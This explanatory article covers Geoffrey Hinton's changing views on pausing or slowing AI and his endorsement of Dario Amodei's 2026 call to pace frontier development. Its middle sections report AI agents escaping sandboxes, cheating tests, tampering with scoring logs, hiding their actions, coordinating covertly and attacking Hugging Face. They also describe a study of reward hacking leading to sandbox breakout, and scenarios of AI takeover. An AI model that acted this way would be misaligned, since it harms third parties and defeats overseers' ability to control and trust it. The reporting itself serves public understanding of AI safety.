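# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 endorsement of Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development

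## Hinton's views on slowing AI, 2023 to August 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Two days later Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had called Amodei's warning sensible on the Australian programme ABC Radio National Breakfast. Hinton had spent much of the previous three years telling interviewers that nobody was going to stop AI, so this section examines exactly what he had opposed.

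### Hinton and Amodei

Hinton is a British-Canadian cognitive psychologist and computer scientist, now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a 2026 essay about one of his interviews, he wanted to know how people learn when he was a student at Cambridge, and he took up computers because he thought they might offer a way to model the brain. He settled on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, loosely like brain cells, that learn by adjusting how strongly the units affect one another. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, a 2025 interview on the One Decision podcast, Hinton recalled that for about fifty years people in AI thought the idea was rubbish and tried to write down rules of reasoning instead.

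In 2012, Hinton and two of his students at Toronto built a network that could learn from many photographs to tell a flower from a dog. Allyn described this work as the foundation of many later AI tools, including ChatGPT, in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* (2023). Hinton sold his company to Google in 2013 and worked there for a decade. In 2024, he and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on the foundations of AI (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, 2026).

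Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is the reason most accounts give. Brown also mentioned his age in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and Hinton said in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* that at 75 he had decided he should retire.

Allyn reported that two things had alarmed Hinton. A chatbot he was testing at Google seemed to understand a joke, and he came to think that AI with more general intelligence than a person might be only five years away, rather than the 30 to 50 he had long assumed. Later that year, he gave a more technical reason to Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio transcript from November 2023. He said that 10,000 copies of one neural network can each learn from different data and share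 what they learn by sending each other changes to their connections, while people have to rely on talking and writing.

Amodei had worked on AI for twelve years by the time of his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He co-founded Anthropic with researchers who had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over safety concerns. He describes Anthropic as a middle way. He argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that if careful developers refuse to build it, people either lose its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He therefore thinks Anthropic should build carefully, succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety. He acknowledges that this has brought accusations of hype and of seeking rules that suit his own firm. He has written at length about AI's benefits and risks, most recently before September in "The Adolescence of Technology",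 a 20,000-word essay published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running software, rather than only answering questions. *Superintelligence* means AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

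*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Hinton tends to put the problem more narrowly. In the 2023 conversation with Rothman, he asked whether people can give AI systems goals that lead them to do useful things and never want to take over, and he added that nobody knew how. The outcome he fears is *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that act against human interests.

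Hinton's argument for why this might happen starts with sub-goals. Someone who wants to fly home to the United States has the sub-goal of getting to an airport, and an AI system also needs to set itself sub-goals to be useful. Gaining more control is a sub-goal that helps with almost every other aim, and Hinton expects a capable system to work this out quickly. It would then have a reason to keep people from interfering, even if the goals they gave it were harmless. He did not think cutting the system off from machinery and networks would help, since a system much cleverer than its keepers could talk them into acting for it.

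### A pause, pacing and a prohibition

People have made three rather different proposals under the general heading of slowing AI, and news reports often run them together.

A *pause* is a halt, usually for a stated time, to training AI models above some level of capability. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs would spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit, and could continue work on smaller systems. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter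 Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale.

*Pacing* is Amodei's word for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He states in his essay that training and technical progress would continue. Companies would take whatever time they needed to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Unlike a pause, pacing therefore has no start and end date.

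The last proposal, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a *prohibition* on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition has no time limit and would end only if both conditions were met.

A company could obey the prohibition and still improve its models as fast as it liked, as long as they fell short of superintelligence. A company that followed Amodei's plan might still reach superintelligence, only later. A six-month pause could end without making anyone safer. A person can consistently reject one of these proposals and accept another, as Hinton more or less did.

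### 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, and the institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer and former colleague of Hinton's. Hinton did not sign the letter, as he confirmed to CNN at the start of May (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*).

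Hinton still worked at Google when the letter came out, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reported that he had been holding back from criticising any company while he worked there. Loyalty to Google does not seem to explain why he didn't sign, since he continued to reject a pause after he left, for reasons unrelated to the company. "If people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't," he told CNN, and BigDATAwire (2023) quoted his next sentence: "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it." He also told Allyn that the research would happen in China anyway because the productivity gains were so large.

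In the same week, Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. In that interview he also said he was among those who think AI is an existential risk, and that the risk was close enough to require a great deal of work right away. On 5 May he wrote on Twitter that development should continue because the possible benefits were so great, but that people should also put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe".

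Hinton gave three reasons against the pause: rivals would not stop, nobody could check whether they had stopped, and the technology was too useful to give up. None of these is an argument that a pause would be bad if everyone kept to it.

His forecast proved broadly correct. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was still advancing rapidly six months after the letter, though the debate had made the public more uneasy about it. This supports his reasons less than it seems to, because American companies never stopped, so nobody found out what Chinese companies would have done if they had.

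Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 was a bad idea, but for a different reason. He wrote in September 2026 that the idea "made little sense back then" because no one could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. That objection stops applying once models improve enough, and Amodei says it no longer applies. Hinton's objection does not go away as models improve, because better models don't make rival countries trust each other or open their data centres to inspection. If anything, they give countries more to lose by stopping.

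On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. The new statement also lacked that detail but, as Fortune noted, it did not call for a pause. That is why so many people who disagreed about what to do could sign it. It committed Hinton to nothing beyond what he had been telling reporters all month.

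Hinton's most quoted remark from this period dates from that November. Rothman had put to him the view of an ordinary person who never asked for AI and wonders why the developers don't just unplug it. Hinton replied that it was "not unreasonable" to say that people would be better off without AI. He compared it with fossil fuels, saying that we would have been far more primitive without them but that they may not have been worth the risk. He did not think AI would be stopped, though, and said that stopping "might be a sensible move, but it's far too late". Nations compete, and no single one of them could stop the technology. He said a really effective United Nations possibly could, although even then AI's uses in medicine would make it very hard, and governments also want autonomous weapons.

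In context, Hinton's "far too late" was a political forecast, and he partly agreed with the people it disappointed. Quoted alone, the phrase can sound like despair or like contentment with the way things were going. When Rothman asked what should be done, Hinton answered, "I have no advice." He said that with climate change, people at least know what a solution would look like.

### 2025: "not going to stop it", and a signature

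Hinton gave the same forecast eighteen months later. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO, in a transcript that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 16 June, he said people were not going to stop AI because "it's too good for too many things". His examples were health care, education and battle robots. He said no country that sells weapons would want to give up the robots, and pointed out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses. This time he also had advice. He wanted strong regulation that would let companies profit only by doing things that are good for people in general, and he said the world really needed a competent world government, though he did not expect it to get one.

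In July Sir Richard Dearlove, a co-host of the One Decision podcast, suggested that Hinton's argument pointed towards a global treaty like the Cold War's nuclear arms agreements. Hinton disagreed. He said that nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI is mostly very good, and that AI is also much harder to monitor. An inspector would need access to all of a country's servers, and he said no country will grant that because the inspector could then see everything. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he said.

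He did think all countries, including China, could cooperate on one problem, how to keep an AI from taking over, because no government wants that to happen. The United States and the Soviet Union had worked together in the same way to prevent nuclear war. In his view, the only hope was to find out how to build a superintelligence that does not want to get rid of people.

Three months after that interview, Hinton signed the call for a prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named him on the day of the launch, 22 October 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* includes him in the organisers' list of signatories. His signature is well documented but harder to reconcile with what he said in July.

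Part of the answer is that Hinton signed something narrower than a halt to AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a demand for adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website dates to the following March. The release also discusses using controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, so the medical benefits that Hinton kept bringing up would largely remain possible. His signature also expressed what he thought should happen, while in the interviews he was mostly predicting what would happen.

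A prohibition needs inspectors as much as a pause does, and Hinton had said in July that no country would let them in. It also needs a definition of superintelligence, and the institute gave two. Its press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The statement's own page describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans at *essentially all* of them, which a developer would presumably reach later. In 2023 Rothman had praised Hinton for consistency, contrasting him with people who call AI unstoppable and then sign a letter to stop it for six months. By the end of October 2025 Hinton had done something somewhat similar, although he had asked for safety conditions rather than a delay.

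### 2026: the companies and the "bind"

In 2023, whenever someone asked Hinton why AI could not be stopped, he cited China first. Over the next three years he talked more and more about the companies. Asked in December 2025 what had changed most since he left Google, he told Zhao (2025) that even more money and resources were pouring into AI, then mentioned the huge numbers of very smart Chinese graduate students working on it. In an interview that Fortune first ran in August 2025 and republished in March 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*), he said that short-term profit drives research for the companies' owners, while researchers mostly follow their curiosity from one small problem to the next.

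At a conference in New York in late May 2026, he turned this into an evolutionary argument. He said that competition between warring bands produced human nature, including our loyalty to our own group and our nastiness to others. Companies now compete to make the cleverest and most capable AI, and he expected that race to produce beings that "aren't nice" to us. He told the audience that someone who wanted a trillion dollars quickly would build one enormous computer, while someone who cared about the future of humanity would place many smaller bets on making better beings. Lichtenberg, who reported the talk, gave Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years as 10 to 20 per cent.

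Hinton applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, saying on the Big Technology podcast that it was "caught in a bind" (*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*). He said the company had to raise money to compete with the others and, though it was doing the best it could, found it very difficult to hold on to its primary goal of developing AI in a way that is good for people. He added that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits for their shareholders but no legal duty not to wipe out human beings. The interview probably took place before mid-June, because the programme notes in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design* advertise an 18 June event as upcoming.

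Hinton's criticism was fairly sympathetic, since he objected to the position Anthropic's leaders were in and did not accuse them of bad faith. It also bears directly on what Amodei proposed three months later. If a careful company cannot slow down without losing its investors and its place in the race, it has a strong reason to want all the leading companies to slow down together. Amodei makes this point himself when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without losing commercial advantage. A sceptic could use the same fact to argue that a company under such pressure will ask for whatever relieves it.

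Hinton's own remedy that summer was regulation, and he had become more specific about it than in 2023. In a CNN interview that The Daily Beast covered in *Godfather of AI Sounds Alarm on Trump’s Crazy Tech Strategy*, he said the law should require companies to do significant testing. On the Big Technology podcast, he dismissed as nonsense the industry's complaint that regulation would act as a brake. He compared progress to an accelerator and regulation to a steering wheel, and said the companies were asking for permission to develop a very fast car without a steering wheel.

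He also told the podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, that he was more optimistic than a year or two earlier, and he saw two possible ways to make superintelligence safe. One was to design AI that cares about people, though he complained that almost no resources were going into this. The other was Bengio's proposal for AI systems that make predictions and give advice but are not agents and do nothing on their own in the physical world. By 2026, then, Hinton could name two lines of research that a delay would give researchers more time to pursue, whereas in 2023 he could suggest only that they use the time to think hard.

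Hinton's forecast had not changed. From May 2023 to July 2025 he said in nearly the same words that people would not stop AI, and when he added his signature in October 2025, he did not offer a new account of how anyone would enforce a halt. But those remarks were all about stopping. In these interviews he hardly discussed whether the leading companies could continue more slowly. He came closest with the steering-wheel comparison, where he took care to say that the rules he wanted would not slow the car.

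## Amodei's call of 12 September 2026 and the events behind it

Amodei's essay considered whether the leading companies could keep going at a slower pace, a question Hinton had mostly passed over. Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had come to think that spending on safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without anyone asking them to.

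### AI that speeds up the building of AI

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. A company trains a model that can write software and run experiments, then sets many copies of it to work on the next model, writing training code, building tests and trying out ideas. The next model arrives sooner, or turns out better, than it would have if people had done all the work, and it can then do a larger share of the work on its own successor.

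How much this matters depends on how much each new model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a new model, and help from AI cuts this to six. If the help never improves, the company keeps producing a model every six months, twice as fast as before but at a steady rate. If each new model halves the time again, the next ones take three months, then six weeks, and the company could in theory build any number of models within two years of starting. In practice this could not last long, because experiments take time to run and computing power is limited. Amodei worries that progress might still accelerate enough to "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He wrote that companies should pursue this kind of progress very carefully, "if at all".

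Much of what the companies have published about this concerns code. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported that month that it was producing eight times as much code per quarter, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a long-running Anthropic experiment in which the company's models now clearly beat people at making AI training run faster when both have the same fixed amount of time. The evidence is less clear for research taste, roughly the judgement of what is worth trying.

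OpenAI also backed the idea that AI development might one day need pacing. In a July statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate frontier development so much that the world would need to slow it. Amodei cites a separate OpenAI publication as evidence that this acceleration has already started across the industry.

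The amount of code written is a poor guide to the speed of progress. A research team might spend half its time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI made the coding eight times faster and changed nothing else, the whole job would take 56 per cent as long as before, so the team would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the team would be only twice as fast unless AI also helped with the other half.

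The most detailed outside evidence came two months after the essay, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their risks. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

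METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

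METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now works at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the following year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

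These findings support Amodei's description of his own company fairly well. He dated the change to the summer of 2026, whereas METR measured a faster trend from October 2025, but METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. The findings are narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had estimated progress only on tasks with clear answers, and it's hard to know how far that carries over to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

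Amodei's claim that the loop has started "across the industry" is harder to support than his claim about Anthropic. METR studied only one company from the inside, and the speed-up it measured was smaller when it included other developers' models, though it did not determine why.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test of its agents' hacking ability, the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and software. OpenAI had placed each agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept it away from the rest of the internet.

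OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described a hack lasting several days that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. The researchers examined events from 26 June to 13 July, while OpenAI dated the incident itself to 7–13 July.

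Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, wrote that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheated answers, and some tried to tamper with its logs. Vonk, drawing on the same investigation, wrote that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Defense One (2026) reported that the agents also disguised their actions and sacrificed themselves.

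Nearly everything the agents did served to get a high score. OpenAI said its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had gained access to secret information that would help it cheat. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) noted that some researchers think even the word "rogue" makes AI sound too human, since people had set the goal the system was working towards. That objection is reasonable, but it makes the incident only slightly less worrying, because a harmless goal was enough to lead the agents to attack Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not asked them to do.

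Amodei acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and that its economic cost was minimal, but its scale alarmed the investigators. Cotra wrote that it was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents behaving in ways their programmers had not intended. Giving her personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

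Researchers told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security would not be enough by itself to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One of Amodei's main competitors had therefore slowed down for a while before he asked the industry to do so, without waiting for other companies.

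The investigators had good access to the records, but METR was not allowed to question the model that led the attack, which OpenAI said was an internal research model it had never meant to release. The investigators stated that, apart from a few cases they marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he asked every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

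Anthropic's research suggests one way that training can produce this sort of behaviour. Companies train agents partly by rewarding high scores on tasks, so if a task has a loophole that earns a high score, training can reward the agent for using it. Vonk describes a study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that had known loopholes. By the end, the model cheated in some way in 40 per cent of its attempts. In simulated tests it also broke out of its sandbox, stole login details and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did in reality. Anthropic had set out to produce a badly trained model, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't measure how often its released models cheat. But the company also admitted that it had failed to filter out some faulty training tasks, and that this had contributed to its own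 recent incidents.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone else controls. He thought the takeover could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

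Six to 12 months after the essay is March to September 2027. Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do by then, not predicting that one would do it. The warning combines his two reasons for slowing down, because it assumes that capabilities keep improving quickly while alignment stays about where it is. The first assumption looks stronger for hacking than for many other skills. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so hacking is closer than most work to the well-specified tasks on which METR found the speed-up. Taking over the whole internet is still far harder than breaking into one company, and we can't tell from the July attack alone how quickly AI will get from one to the other.

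### The employees' letter and the September resignations

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a letter he had signed. Employees of the leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A few days later, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, put the number at 1,324.

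*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter as a request for help in building the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter was specifically about automated AI development, meaning AI that builds AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it contains no call for a stop or a pause. Amodei went considerably further in September when he wrote that the companies had to slow down now.

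The letter's modest wording probably helped it attract senior people. Amodei signed, as did two of Anthropic's other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Its supporters therefore included company leaders as well as worried staff.

In early September, a few days before the essay came out, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees supported him. One of them, the safety lead Evan Hubinger, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

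On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Joe Benton wrote in a Substack post that he had left an Anthropic safety team "to hold AI companies accountable". He said many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". By his account, less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Hinton had described much the same dilemma that summer.

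The resignations show how seriously some insiders took the danger, but they add little evidence about its size, since Coxon and Benton were largely responding to the same developments as Amodei. Coxon and Amodei agreed about what was happening but disagreed about whether Anthropic was handling it responsibly. Amodei's signature on the July letter shows that he had been thinking about pacing for at least six weeks, so his essay may not have been a response to Coxon, despite the timing.

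### What an extra year or two is for

Amodei had rejected the 2023 pause because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong when companies build it badly. To find out why agents cheat, conspire or attack other systems, labs can study agents that have done so.

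One use for the time would be *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Amodei compares it to taking an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. He admits that the methods do not always give a clear answer and researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside these models, but he thinks a focused effort could bring great improvement in one to two years. He says that if developers had even an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reach "critical levels of capability", they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Slowing down would also give the public more time to decide how society should use the technology.

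Gaining a year or two would take a fairly sharp slowdown if the danger is as close as Amodei fears. If models would reach a critical level in one year at today's rate, companies would have to halve their rate of progress to gain one more year, or cut it to a third to gain two. For Anthropic, if METR's estimate is right, halving the rate would mean returning to roughly its pace before October 2025. If the critical level is only six months away, companies would have to cut the rate to a third to gain one year, or to a fifth to gain two. These figures are based on progress otherwise being steady. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the companies would have to slow down by more.

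Halving the rate is perhaps less drastic than it sounds. The pace before October 2025 did not feel slow to most people, and Amodei says in his essay that progress "will still seem fast". His plan for slowing down has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants every frontier company to let a team of outside safety assessors, or *embedded evaluators*, work inside it permanently, with access much like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Including the training process matters because an evaluator who saw only finished products would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

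Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did. It promised the evaluators desks, access badges, company laptops and a contract giving them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic can remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The same day, Sam Altman said on X that OpenAI would also take embedded evaluators.

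Outsiders would be brought in because a company decides what goes into its own reports, however long they are. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

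Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to check whether companies are keeping to any limits they agree on later, though the evaluators would not slow development by themselves. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power behind it. Vonk objected that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and writes their contract. Amodei's plan partly answers both objections, because he asks governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other frontier companies. Until they do, evaluators can publish a bad finding but cannot make a company act on it.

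METR's study of research at Anthropic began a month before the essay and ended almost seven weeks after it, so it gives an early indication of how outside evaluation works in practice. METR reached and published its own conclusions, including an estimate that was probably awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For this study, Anthropic also had the right to redact any information that was not already public, though METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

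Anthropic said it had made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is sensible, but it makes a slowdown harder to verify. Others would need evidence of how quickly a company is progressing, and why, to confirm that it had slowed down, but competitors could use the same evidence to speed up. OpenAI had been more open about the Hugging Face attack, whose details were embarrassing but probably gave away fewer commercial secrets. Evaluators may therefore find it easier to tell the public about incidents than about speed. They could still see the evidence themselves, and rival companies might accept their word, but the public would have to take more on trust.

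### Coordination among companies in democracies

The next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. This is the part of the plan that would slow AI down, but when Amodei published it, no companies had agreed with each other on a limit.

Amodei wants the companies to act together because each of them loses by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which all the players would do better if everyone held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others choose. Anthropic had used the same reasoning to argue against pausing by itself. In a passage that Stephen Downes quoted in his commentary on Amodei's essay, it said that a pause by one lab "would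 change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that was missing.

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, because companies can use them to keep prices high and avoid the cost of competing. An agreement between AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look very similar, even if they all signed it for the sake of safety. Amodei therefore asks for government support, which could include waivers allowing American AI companies to coordinate and set standards without breaking the law.

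An earlier proposal faced the same problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer should pause some of its research whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause similar work while they all investigated. The paper concludes that the scheme is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, particularly antitrust law. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress might look even more like an agreement to restrict competition, because they could apply all the time rather than only after a failed test.

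Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argued that there are other ways to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Even with an exemption, the companies would not be obliged to agree on a limit. A law that set the limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other. Amodei discussed principles for such legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

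### Coordination with authoritarian governments

Finally, Amodei asks the United States and other democracies to try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Without them, Chinese companies could speed up while American ones slowed down. Only governments can make these agreements, and Anthropic can do little except argue for them.

Amodei suggests starting with agreements that serve everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The most ambitious agreement would be a speed limit on AI that builds AI, which he considers unlikely. A state gives up little by promising not to help terrorists make a plague, and it would have its own reasons to keep the promise. A speed limit would require it to hold back a technology that could bring it wealth and military power, and to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

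Verifying compliance is the weakest point in Amodei's idea of coordinating with authoritarian states. Inside an American company, embedded evaluators could at least look at the training process. Amodei writes that governments must take the difficulty of verification seriously, and he qualifies the whole idea with "to the extent this is possible". Hinton had reached a similar view in 2025, when he said that governments might cooperate to stop AI from taking over but would never give inspectors access to all their servers.

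Amodei's answer is to make the earlier steps worth taking even if this one fails. He says that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work without giving up the United States' lead in AI. Keeping that lead limits how far the democracies could slow down by themselves. If American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones, a one-year delay would leave them level. To slow down for longer and keep any lead, they would need China to slow down too, or some way to hold it back.

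## What Hinton said on Australian radio in September 2026

Hinton gave his opinion of Amodei's essay on ABC Radio National Breakfast, in an interview that Wood reported on 14 September for the trade publication Insurance Business. Wood quoted Hinton directly only once and paraphrased his other main claims, so the words "sensible" and "foolish" in the article may not be Hinton's own.

### The interview, claim by claim

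According to Wood, Hinton said Amodei's warning was sensible. Amodei had published a warning that AI was improving faster than people could learn to control it, and a three-step plan for slowing it down. Wood does not mention Hinton's opinion of the plan, but still took Hinton to be supporting a slowdown. So did the ABC, judging by the title of its story in Wood's link. Wood does not indicate how much Hinton thought companies should slow down, or who should make them do it.

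Hinton then said that most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. He said that nobody knows whether people could control such systems, and that it would be foolish to build them before solving that problem.

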